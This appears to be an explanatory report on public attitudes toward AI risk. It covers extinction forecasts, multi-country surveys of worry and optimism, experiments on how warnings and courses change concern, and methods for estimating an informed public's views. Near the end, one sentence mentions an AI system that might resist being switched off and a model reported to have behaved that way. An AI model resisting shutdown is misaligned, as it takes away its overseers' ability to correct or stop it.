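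But someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people. Across the tournament's participants, the correlations between short-term accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero. Participants with high reciprocal scores did tend to give lower risk estimates, including the five top-scoring AI experts, whose median forecast for extinction was 0.24%. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better on this score only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts, so predicting each other well may not make them better judges of AI.

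The accuracy check gives less reason to trust the public's forecasts. The typical score in a sample of educated members of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among the tournament's participants. Even the superforecasters and experts, taken individually, failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Their median forecasts were much better than most individual ones, which is a good reason to pay more attention to a group's median than to any one person's P(doom).

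### Why tiny probabilities are hard to measure

The wording of a question can affect the answer far more than who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute used two formats to ask members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

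Neither number is a reliable measure of what the public believes. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 5% because it feels like a small percentage, without considering that it means one chance in 20. The examples could have pushed estimates too low by suggesting that extinction is about as unlikely as a freak accident. Many participants had probably never put a number on the risk before and came up with one to suit the question.

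People who work with probabilities should be less easily swayed. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect was surprising and that it had probably affected experts and superforecasters less. The employee added that researchers have done little work on forecasting such low probabilities. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also answered in percentages, and their median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. That may be more than a coincidence, since some of them may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

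Rewards for accuracy don't solve the problem. Under the Brier score, the expected cost of misreporting a belief is the square of the difference between the belief and the answer. Saying 90% when you believe 60% costs 0.09. Saying 1% when you believe 0.1% costs

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

The second answer is wrong by a factor of ten, but its penalty is about 1,100 times smaller than the first's. A participant who wants to maximise their reward has almost no reason to spend time deciding between 1% and 0.1%, even though the choice changes the expected number of deaths tenfold.

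Careless answers also distort the average more when most people think the risk is tiny. If 95 people believe the risk is 0.01% and five others type 50% because they have no idea, the average is about 2.5%, or about 250 times what almost everyone believes. The median stays at 0.01%, but even a median can't correct for a question that leads most people to the same wrong number.

Questions about smaller harms avoid much of this, because the probabilities are large enough for people to tell apart and the events may happen soon enough for researchers to check. Harford thinks we might also learn something about the larger risks from them. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, so researchers should be able to start scoring those forecasts within a few years.

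## Countries with more AI skill and use

The countries most worried about AI are mostly rich Western ones where many people use it every day. Heavy use is unlikely to be the cause of that worry, because daily users in at least two of those countries are less worried than other people there.

### Gallup's "Worried West"

Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported the first results of the project, which will eventually cover more than 140 countries. Optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries, but worry was high in the West.

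In the United States, 74% of people who had heard of AI said it made them feel worried, the highest share of any country surveyed. Antipov (2026), in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, lists the Netherlands next (67%), followed by Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). In these seven countries, an average of 29% of people used AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West".

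In some countries, heavy AI use goes with optimism. Singapore had the highest share of daily users (46%), and more than 80% of its AI-aware adults expected AI to improve their daily lives. In China, 35% used AI daily. *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI* (Gil, 2026) reports that 93% of AI-aware Chinese adults thought AI would mostly help their country, compared with 36% of Americans. Across all 37 countries, positive feelings generally rose with AI use, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

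The 74% figure for Americans is much higher than the 52% who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, partly because the questions differ. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe testing a question that made people choose between "more hopeful" and "more worried". Participants resisted the choice, and one in India called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so someone who is mostly hopeful can still count as worried.

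Gallup also asked these questions only of people who had heard of AI. That was 96% of adults in Singapore but 12% in Malawi, so at most 12% of Malawian adults could have been worried about AI. If Gallup had counted everyone, the gap in worry between rich and poor countries would probably have been wider.

### AI talent in 27 countries

In Study 1, Tully and colleagues compared countries by AI expertise instead of AI use. They used the "talent" score from the 2021 Global AI Index, produced by the news company Tortoise Media. The score combines online programming activity, AI coursework and the number of people with AI-related job titles, using data from websites such as GitHub, Coursera and LinkedIn. Scores ranged from 1.72 to 100, with the United States well ahead.

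They set these scores against an Ipsos survey of 19,504 online adults in 28 countries, conducted in November and December 2021. All the countries except Peru had a talent score. The researchers averaged agreement with four statements about AI products and companies, the same four they used to measure receptivity in Study 5. This average ranged from 37% to 80% across countries. Because a few countries had very high talent scores, the researchers used the natural logarithm of the score:

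agreement (%) = 78.7 − 8.80 × ln(AI talent)

The equation predicts 58% agreement in a country with a talent score of 10 and 38% in one with a score of 100. Each doubling of the talent score lowers the predicted agreement by about 6.1 percentage points (8.80 × ln 2). Leaving out the United States hardly changed the coefficient, which went from −8.80 to −8.95.

Developed countries tend to have more AI specialists and may be less enthusiastic about AI for other reasons. Tully and colleagues therefore adjusted for the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The coefficient shrank from −8.80 to −5.27, so development may account for about 40% of the original link. The adjusted coefficient, equivalent to a drop of about 3.6 points per doubling, is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9.5 to −1.0. When the researchers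 instead adjusted separately for the three parts of the index and for economic and population growth, the coefficient was −5.86, but six predictors are a lot for 27 countries.

The talent score is also a weak measure of what ordinary people know. Even if 1% of a country's adults worked in AI, its average answers to Ipsos would depend mostly on the other 99%, who may know little about AI. The score also seems to use the number of people rather than their share of the population, which would favour large countries. It may miss specialists in places where programmers use other websites.

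Study 1 measures only how favourably people see AI products, not whether they fear them. Ipsos also asks whether AI products make people nervous, but the researchers didn't use those answers.

### The ecological fallacy

The *ecological fallacy* is assuming that a pattern between groups also holds between the individuals in them. Gallup's figures for two of the most worried countries, which Antipov reports, show why it matters here.

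| Share worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI | All who had heard of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% | 64% |

Daily users were the least worried group in both countries. But American daily users were more worried than the average Canadian, and about as worried as Canadians who had never used AI.

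An invented example shows how a country can have both more users and more worry, even if its users are calmer. Suppose that 29% of people in country A use AI daily and 17% in country B, as in Gallup's two groups of countries. In A, 60% of daily users and 75% of other people are worried. In B, the figures are 30% and 45%. Overall worry is then

- A: 0.29 × 60 + 0.71 × 75 ≈ 71%
- B: 0.17 × 30 + 0.83 × 45 ≈ 42%

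In both countries, daily users are 15 points less worried than other people, but both groups are 30 points more worried in A than in B. A has more daily users, which lowers its average worry by about 2 points, so its average is still about 28 points higher than B's.

In the real American figures, the 6-point gap between daily users and people who had never used AI could be due to chance, and less frequent users were more worried than either group. Among Americans who had never used AI, 74% were worried, the same as the overall figure, so about 74% of users as a whole must have been worried too. Only daily use was linked to less worry, and Diego-Rosell told Gault that the cause of this link was "the biggest unanswered question".

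Education is another example. In Study 1, each extra year of schooling in a country went with 4.3 points less agreement with the favourable statements about AI. But Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that within countries, people with less education were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Although the two surveys measured different attitudes, using the first result to predict the second would probably have given the wrong direction.

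Links between countries can also look much stronger than links between people. In Study 1, the correlation between talent and agreement across countries works out at about −0.60. In Study 5, the correlation between individuals' test scores and agreement with the same four statements was only −0.07. The studies measured knowledge differently, but averaging by country also makes a link look stronger because it removes most of the differences between people in the same country.

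*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries about AI taking jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Even a national trait that perfectly predicted every country's average attitude could therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.26 (√0.07) with individual attitudes.

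### Countries that say they understand AI

The ranking of countries by AI knowledge reverses when people rate themselves. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, people in advanced economies reported less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones. About half of all respondents said they didn't feel they understood AI, although three in five said they could use it effectively.

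Emerging economies also tend to be more positive about AI. In a poll described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, and Nigeria was the most positive. So people seem to be less worried about AI in countries where they claim more knowledge of it, but they are less favourable towards it in countries with more AI specialists. These comparisons could be used to argue either that knowledge calms people or that it worries them.

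Neither would be good evidence. Even within a country, people's ratings of their own knowledge have little to do with their test scores. People in different countries may also have different standards for claiming to understand something, so two people who choose the same answer may not know the same amount.

Worldwide, approval of AI and nervousness about it have grown together. According to Ipsos figures in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and the share who felt nervous about them rose to 52%. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026*, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common in Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, and people increasingly felt both.

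### Other reasons rich countries may worry more

Wealth predicts national attitudes to AI fairly well. According to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, every surveyed country with a GDP per person below $36,000 expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, while richer countries were the most cautious. Singapore was an exception, both rich and optimistic. Wealth also can't explain why English-speaking countries were consistently more negative than Western European ones in the nine-country poll in YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. The surveys that Bautista and colleagues analysed don't fit the pattern either, since the Philippines was the most concerned country, while Japan and South Korea were comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

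People in rich countries may worry more because those countries have more office jobs that AI could replace. Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect job losses. But Gil points out that Singaporeans are optimistic even though the International Monetary Fund considers 77% of Singapore's workers highly exposed to AI.

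People whose living standards have risen quickly may expect a new technology to continue the trend. This explanation fits China and Vietnam, where 91% thought AI would mostly help their country. But Bangladesh's economy has also grown quickly for much of this century, and only 34% there thought so. Economic growth also made no significant difference in Study 1, although past growth isn't the same as expected growth.

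Trust in government could also affect how much people worry about AI. In the 25-country survey, Pew Research Center found that people who trusted their own country to regulate AI tended to be more enthusiastic about it. People who expect their government to prevent the worst outcomes have less reason to fear AI, however much they know about it. But people who like AI may also be more inclined to think their government can manage it.

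Gault suggests that Americans are worried partly because AI company insiders keep telling them that the technology could end all life on Earth. Some of the best-known warnings, including Jacob Coxon's when he resigned from Anthropic, came in September, after Gallup had finished interviewing, though earlier coverage could still have had an effect. Diego-Rosell offered Gault another explanation, that people who are already stressed or worried may react more negatively to AI. This might apply to Egypt and Palestine, the only places besides the United States where negative feelings about AI were more common than positive ones.

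Some of the optimism in poorer countries may come from how researchers choose their samples. Ipsos surveyed people online for the data in Study 1. In countries where many people are offline, such a sample will overrepresent educated city dwellers. TechNative's *AI Meets Humanity* describes near-universal AI use in a survey of people in India's main cities, at a time when only about 55% of Indians were online. Suppose that 70% of a country's online population and 50% of its offline population had favourable views of AI. If 55% were online, the true figure would be

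0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 50 = 61%

An online survey would overstate it by 9 points. In Study 1, a 9-point gap corresponds to an almost threefold difference in AI talent. Adjusting for human development probably removes part of this bias, since more people are online in developed countries.

Online sampling is unlikely to explain the whole difference between rich and poor countries, because the difference also appears in surveys that reach people offline. Pew interviews people by phone or face to face in most countries, and in its 2026 survey of 37 countries, concern was still especially widespread in high-income ones (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

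## What happens to concern when people are taught about AI

Experiments that randomly assign who learns about AI can show how learning affects worry, which comparisons of people who already know different amounts can't. The experiments so far suggest that warnings about AI raise concern slightly. Lessons on how AI works have mostly left people no more anxious and sometimes more positive, but the evidence for this is weaker. There is little sign that warnings or lessons change how much regulation people want.

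A survey of music students shows why random assignment matters. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, the 149 students who had received AI training averaged 77.6 on an anxiety scale, and the 304 who had not averaged 86.9. Training may have calmed them, or anxious students may have stayed away from it. Suppose that calm students score 65, anxious ones score 100, and training changes nobody. The gap would still appear if 64% of the trained students and 37% of the others were calm to begin with:

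- trained: 0.64 × 65 + 0.36 × 100 ≈ 78
- untrained: 0.37 × 65 + 0.63 × 100 ≈ 87

*AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports a similar link, and warns that it doesn't show that teaching would reduce anxiety.

If a coin toss had decided which students got the training, both groups would have contained about the same share of calm people. Any difference in anxiety afterwards would come from the training or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger. Both groups would also have seen the same news, so a frightening month for AI would have raised average anxiety in both without changing the difference between them. A teacher who surveys only their own students before and after a course can't rule out such outside influences.

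An experiment that randomly assigns people to a lesson measures only the effect of that lesson. Lessons on how AI works, what it can do and why it may be dangerous could have different effects on people's concern.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested warnings about AI on 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The first experiment involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

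Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

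Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed these ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
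| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | No (narrowly) |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

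Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step on a five-point scale. Travis M.'s and Field's smaller experiments also found slight rises, but these could have been due to chance.

The article's main text gives no estimates for the other two sets of headlines, but it includes a chart of all four groups' average ratings. Overall, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

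### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis, and their results mostly count against it. People who read about existential threats didn't consistently become less concerned about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they thought AI was more capable of causing those harms.

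Only one result points the other way. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, which was close to statistically significant, but it rose slightly in the third, which had more participants. The average of the two results, weighted equally, is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

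Ratings may also be a poor measure of distraction. Someone can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, then spend the whole evening reading about extinction. Governments and funders also have limited time and money, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether warnings of catastrophe affect funding or regulators' attention. Hoes was cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

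### An hour of the safety arguments

A longer explanation may have a larger effect, at least on people who are new to the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and drawing out the case for alarm. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies continued largely unimpeded.

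Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they said they had already heard about such arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the drop in their estimates means little. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who barely knew them. In Field's survey, by contrast, the experts who knew more of the safety terms were more worried. The Harvard audience may have been different because people who weren't already worried were less likely to come.

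The rise is hard to attribute to the arguments alone, because there was no comparison group and the audience had just heard a speaker who plainly hoped they would give a higher number. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people shaken by the talk might have underestimated how much they had known. That could explain part of the pattern in the table. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, including them would reduce the average rise from 6 points to about 4.

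Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds produces much larger figures. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a warning may say they are more concerned out of politeness, and even those whose concern rose only slightly can honestly say so. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier project with American and Dutch participants that avoided part of this problem. Researchers asked them before and after the intervention to list what might cause human extinction, then checked whether AI had moved up the list.

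### Forecasts of job losses

Telling people what AI may soon be able to do can also raise concern, but in the best test it didn't change which policies they wanted. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts of when "transformative AI" would cause job losses (2026, 2030 or 2060). According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), the forecast groups combined were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

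If the four groups were the same size, 1,830 people read a forecast and 610 didn't. An experiment of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, so any effect on policy views was probably small. Only one of the three policies, limiting automation, counts as regulation. Someone newly worried about their job might also want a union or a different career.

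Forecasts with earlier dates didn't generally make people more worried. ScienceBlog reports that the most distant forecast, 2060, produced more worry about job loss. Perhaps people in March 2024 found it hard to believe that AI would take their jobs by 2026, and dismissed the message. The university's headline, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, is misleading, because reading a forecast did raise concern.

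Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could provide a more direct test of support for regulation. The first measured willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and the second measured support for AI policies. Hoes and Gilardi don't report in the main text whether the headlines changed either, but other researchers can check using their published data. A rise may be hard to find because support for AI rules is already so high.

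### Courses on how AI works

Courses in AI seem more likely to make people positive about it than to frighten them. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an online course for the general public with recorded lectures, live sessions and reflective assignments. Participants' AI literacy and positive attitudes to AI both rose. But only 169 of the 343 people who registered finished the course. Those who grew bored or uneasy may have been more likely to leave, so the result may not apply to people who wouldn't choose to study AI. Participants may also have become more positive about AI without becoming less afraid of it.

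Fear itself barely changed in a smaller course that measured it. *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* followed 34 trainee teachers who used AI to prepare projects. Their average AI anxiety went from 3.69 to 3.74, and their fear of being replaced from 4.39 to 4.32. With so few people, the true change in overall anxiety could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

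Some course surveys are based on the deficit model. *The World of AI* (2025) describes a course whose survey asked first-year engineering students how effectively the course had helped them overcome fears of job displacement. Students could answer that it had reduced their fears or failed to, but they had no good way to report that it had given them new ones.

Lessons about AI's faults have a different effect from general instruction. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people told about the risks of using chatbots for health advice trusted them less than people who weren't. They rated the chatbots lower on competence, integrity and benevolence, and were less willing to follow their advice or share personal health information. Knowing that a chatbot can invent a drug interaction is part of understanding how AI works, so whether a course makes people more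 or less trusting may depend on how much of it is about failures.

Trust in a chatbot's medical advice is very different from worry about AI in general. A patient who learns to double-check a chatbot's answers might even become less afraid of the chatbot, because they know what to look out for.

### A weekend of deliberation

In deliberative polling, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the topic in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University worked with Meta to run a deliberative poll about chatbots in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with 1,108 people who only answered the surveys.

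An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against proposals on how chatbots should behave. Participants discussed the proposals by video over a weekend. They took a five-question quiz before and after, and in all four countries their scores improved most on the question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate.

| Country | AI has a positive impact (before → after) | Knew what hallucination means (before → after) |
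| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 78% → 82% | 25% → 33% |
| Germany | 56% → 61% | 40% → 60% |
| Spain | 66% → 75% | 29% → 46% |
| United States | 50% → 54% | 34% → 50% |

As people learned about AI, they became more favourable to it but also more likely to agree that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. That agreement rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. Both changes moved them towards the pattern McClain and colleagues found among experts, who were much more positive about AI than the public but just as worried about bias.

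On quiz questions with a single correct answer, scores rose as fewer people chose "Don't know". The weekend seems to have filled gaps in people's knowledge more than it corrected false beliefs, which is roughly how public education works under the deficit model. But Germans learned the most about hallucination, and their attitudes toward AI didn't improve any more than Americans' did, so the knowledge may not have caused the change in attitudes.

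Trying chatbots is another possible cause of the change in mood. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points over the same period. Chang and colleagues also didn't compare that change with the control group's, so events outside the forum could have contributed.

They did make that comparison for the policy proposals, which participants rated from 0 to 10:

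effect = (change among participants) − (change among controls)

Support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.6 points in the United States and 1.1 in Brazil, relative to the control group. Support for using those conversations when the user knows and can delete them rose by 0.5 points in the United States and 0.6 in Brazil. Participants seem to have become more particular about the conditions for using their data, rather than uniformly more or less cautious.

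Most views didn't change detectably. Of 144 comparisons (36 proposals in four countries), 30 showed a significant effect, when about seven would be expected to by chance. Americans changed their minds on only four proposals. Opinion was especially stable on whether people may use a chatbot to help with their relationships if the other person knows, and the effect was below 0.2 points in every country. The unchanged answers are also informative, because people gave them again after hearing the opposing case.

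Chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together, which goes against the prediction that knowledge hardens existing camps. However, these aren't political camps, and disagreeing about how predictable a chatbot should be is unlikely to harm friendships. The comparison with the control group is also less reliable than in a simple experiment, because only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, compared with 74% of those invited to the control group. Forum participants were therefore probably more interested in the subject. The two groups gave similar answers beforehand in three of the countries, but in Germany they differed on 13 of the 36 proposals.

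### Do the three kinds of teaching push concern in different directions?

The effect of teaching people about AI seems to depend on what they are taught. Explaining why AI may be dangerous raises concern about catastrophe, forecasts of what it will do raise concern about jobs, and courses on how it works tend to leave people more positive or no more anxious. But the studies also used different questions, so the lessons may not explain all of the difference. People at Meta's forum, for example, weren't asked whether AI might end humanity, so they could have left more worried about that even though they were more positive about chatbots.

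Whether students with more technical education seem more or less worried about AI can depend on how they are asked. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students at an American university to rate their concern about 12 named risks, such as job displacement and autonomous weapons. The researchers also described ten uses of AI, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, without naming the risks. Students in AI-related fields were more concerned than other students about the named risks, but they saw less risk in the examples and were more willing to adopt AI. The study can't show that their education caused these differences, because it surveyed students only once and included only 23 from outside the main AI programmes.

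There is especially little evidence on how teaching people what AI can do affects their concern. Menon and Zhang gave people forecasts of job losses from AI, which combine capability with harm. Someone who learns only that AI can now design proteins or prove difficult theorems might be delighted, or might worry about what else it will soon be able to do.

A single experiment could compare all three. Researchers would randomly assign people to a lesson on how AI works, one on what it can do, one on the safety arguments, or no lesson, then ask everyone the same questions about worry and regulation. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

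n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.2, that means 400 people per group, or 1,600 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly twice as many for each of their smaller experiments, so the cost of participants shouldn't be an obstacle. Writing three lessons of equal length and quality would be harder.

### How long do the effects last?

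These studies mostly measured people's answers soon after they had learned something, so they are weak evidence of what an informed public would think a year later. Hoes and Gilardi measured responses within a single survey, and Kestin and Soares measured them on the same evening as the talk. If the 0.28-point effect of the existential headlines halved every two weeks, less than 0.02 points would remain after two months.

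Repeated exposure might sustain or strengthen the effect. But general worry in Pew's polls has hardly changed since 2023, despite years of prominent warnings. Perhaps the effect of each warning fades, or people have heard so many that one more makes little difference. Good experiences with AI could also be offsetting some of the worry.

People may remember what they learned about AI after the worry that came with it has faded. Someone who learns why an AI system might resist being switched off may calm down within days but still remember the argument, and may think of it again when they read about a model that behaved that way. Follow-up surveys should therefore measure both what people remember and how worried they are.

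### Who chooses the content?

The people who write the lessons usually have a stake in the result. Soares, who has spent years warning about extinction, was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Meta, which sells AI products, chose the four countries for its forum. The forum's question was what principles should guide chatbots in dealing with users, which leaves little room for someone who thinks companies should stop making chatbots more powerful.

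Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand stronger AI policy, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they openly look for the messages most likely to achieve that. In a study with 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children mobilised people most, and existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group. They attribute the weak response to existential risk partly to people avoiding reminders of death and partly to people having no personal experience to compare it with. They also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in August 2025 after news reports linking suicides to chatbots.

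This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi. A headline can convince someone that AI could cause a catastrophe without prompting them to act, while a story about a child may lead a parent to search online for more information. But a campaign that chooses its facts to spur people to act will teach them about the most moving harms, which aren't necessarily the most likely or the most severe.

Outside vetting helps make briefing materials accurate. Academics and groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the materials for a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 people in India and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The forum's partners were Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to them with safeguards such as having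 to approve an action before it is final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. Vetting can make the answers to such questions balanced, but participants who wanted to ask whether agents are worth the risk would have had to raise that themselves.

The lab's October 2025 event was about Colorado's AI Act, so participants discussed consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use AI systems. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the event.

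Researchers could also measure how much the choice of teacher affects concern. They could have an AI company and a group that wants to halt AI development each write an hour-long lesson, have the same experts check both for errors, and randomly assign people to one or the other. If the two audiences ended up with very different levels of concern, researchers could not predict how worried a better-informed public would be without knowing who had informed it.

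## Estimating the opinion of a better-informed public

Political scientists have a method for estimating what the public would think if it knew more, without having to teach anyone. A rough version of this method suggests that a better-informed public would be much less worried about AI but would want almost as much regulation. The calculation assumes that people who know more about AI have different opinions only because of what they know, so its result is not a prediction.

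### How the method works

The method comes from research on elections. Bartels's *How smart is the American voter?* describes a 1996 study of six US presidential elections that compared people's actual votes with estimates of how they would have voted if "fully informed". The results contradicted two theories: that voters who know little about politics vote as if they knew a lot because they pick up useful hints from other people, and that their mistakes cancel out across millions of votes.

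Nobody can observe the fully informed version of a real voter, so Bartels estimated it from well-informed people with similar backgrounds. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, did the same for opinions on policy, using national surveys from 1988 and 1992. Researchers start by fitting an equation to the survey answers:

opinion = b₀ + b₁K + b₂D + b₃(K × D) + error

K is a person's knowledge score and D is a background characteristic such as gender or income (real studies include many). The last term, called an interaction, allows knowledge to go with different opinions in different groups. The researchers then give everyone the top knowledge score, leave their backgrounds unchanged, and average the predictions:

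informed opinion = average over all people of [b₀ + b₁K_max + b₂D + b₃(K_max × D)]

The difference between this average and actual opinion is the estimated effect of information.

Suppose a survey asks 500 office workers and 500 manual workers whether they are worried about AI, and gives them a short quiz about it. These figures are invented:

| Group | People | Share worried |
| --- | --- | --- |
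| Office workers with high scores | 300 | 60% |
| Office workers with low scores | 200 | 40% |
| Manual workers with high scores | 100 | 20% |
| Manual workers with low scores | 400 | 50% |

Overall, 480 of the 1,000 people are worried, or 48%. If K is 1 for a high score and D is 1 for an office worker (and both are otherwise 0), the equation is

worry = 0.5 − 0.3K − 0.1D + 0.5(K × D)

With K set to 1 for everyone, 60% of office workers and 20% of manual workers would be worried. Each group is half the sample, so 40% of an informed public would be worried, 8 points below the actual share.

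Polling only the high scorers would have given a different answer. Half of them are worried, because three-quarters of them are office workers. The method avoids this skew by weighting each group by its size, however few of its members did well on the quiz. Althaus found that low and unevenly spread political knowledge often causes surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society.

### Rough estimates for AI

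Published polls on AI rarely break down opinion by knowledge and background together, so they don't allow the full method. But they show what public opinion would be if everyone answered like the average member of a group that uses AI more or knows more about it.

| If everyone answered like | Opinion | Actual | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent users (Navigator Research) | More anxious than hopeful about AI | 40% | 26% |
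| | Wants more regulation | 66% | 62% |
| Heavy users (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 39% | 29% |
| | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 63% |
| AI experts (McClain and colleagues) | More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| | More concerned that government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

In all three surveys, worry falls by more than the wish for regulation, though the difference is modest in the Annenberg one.

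The size of each fall depends partly on how many people would have to change. About 44% of Navigator's respondents were not frequent users, and they were 32 points more likely to be anxious, so overall anxiety falls by

0.44 × 32 ≈ 14 points

These estimates repeat the mistake of polling only the high scorers, since frequent users and experts differ from the public in many ways. For the experts, the published figures allow a correction for gender. If every woman in the public answered like a female expert (24% more concerned than excited) and every man like a male one (11%), the result would be about

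(24 + 11) / 2 ≈ 18%

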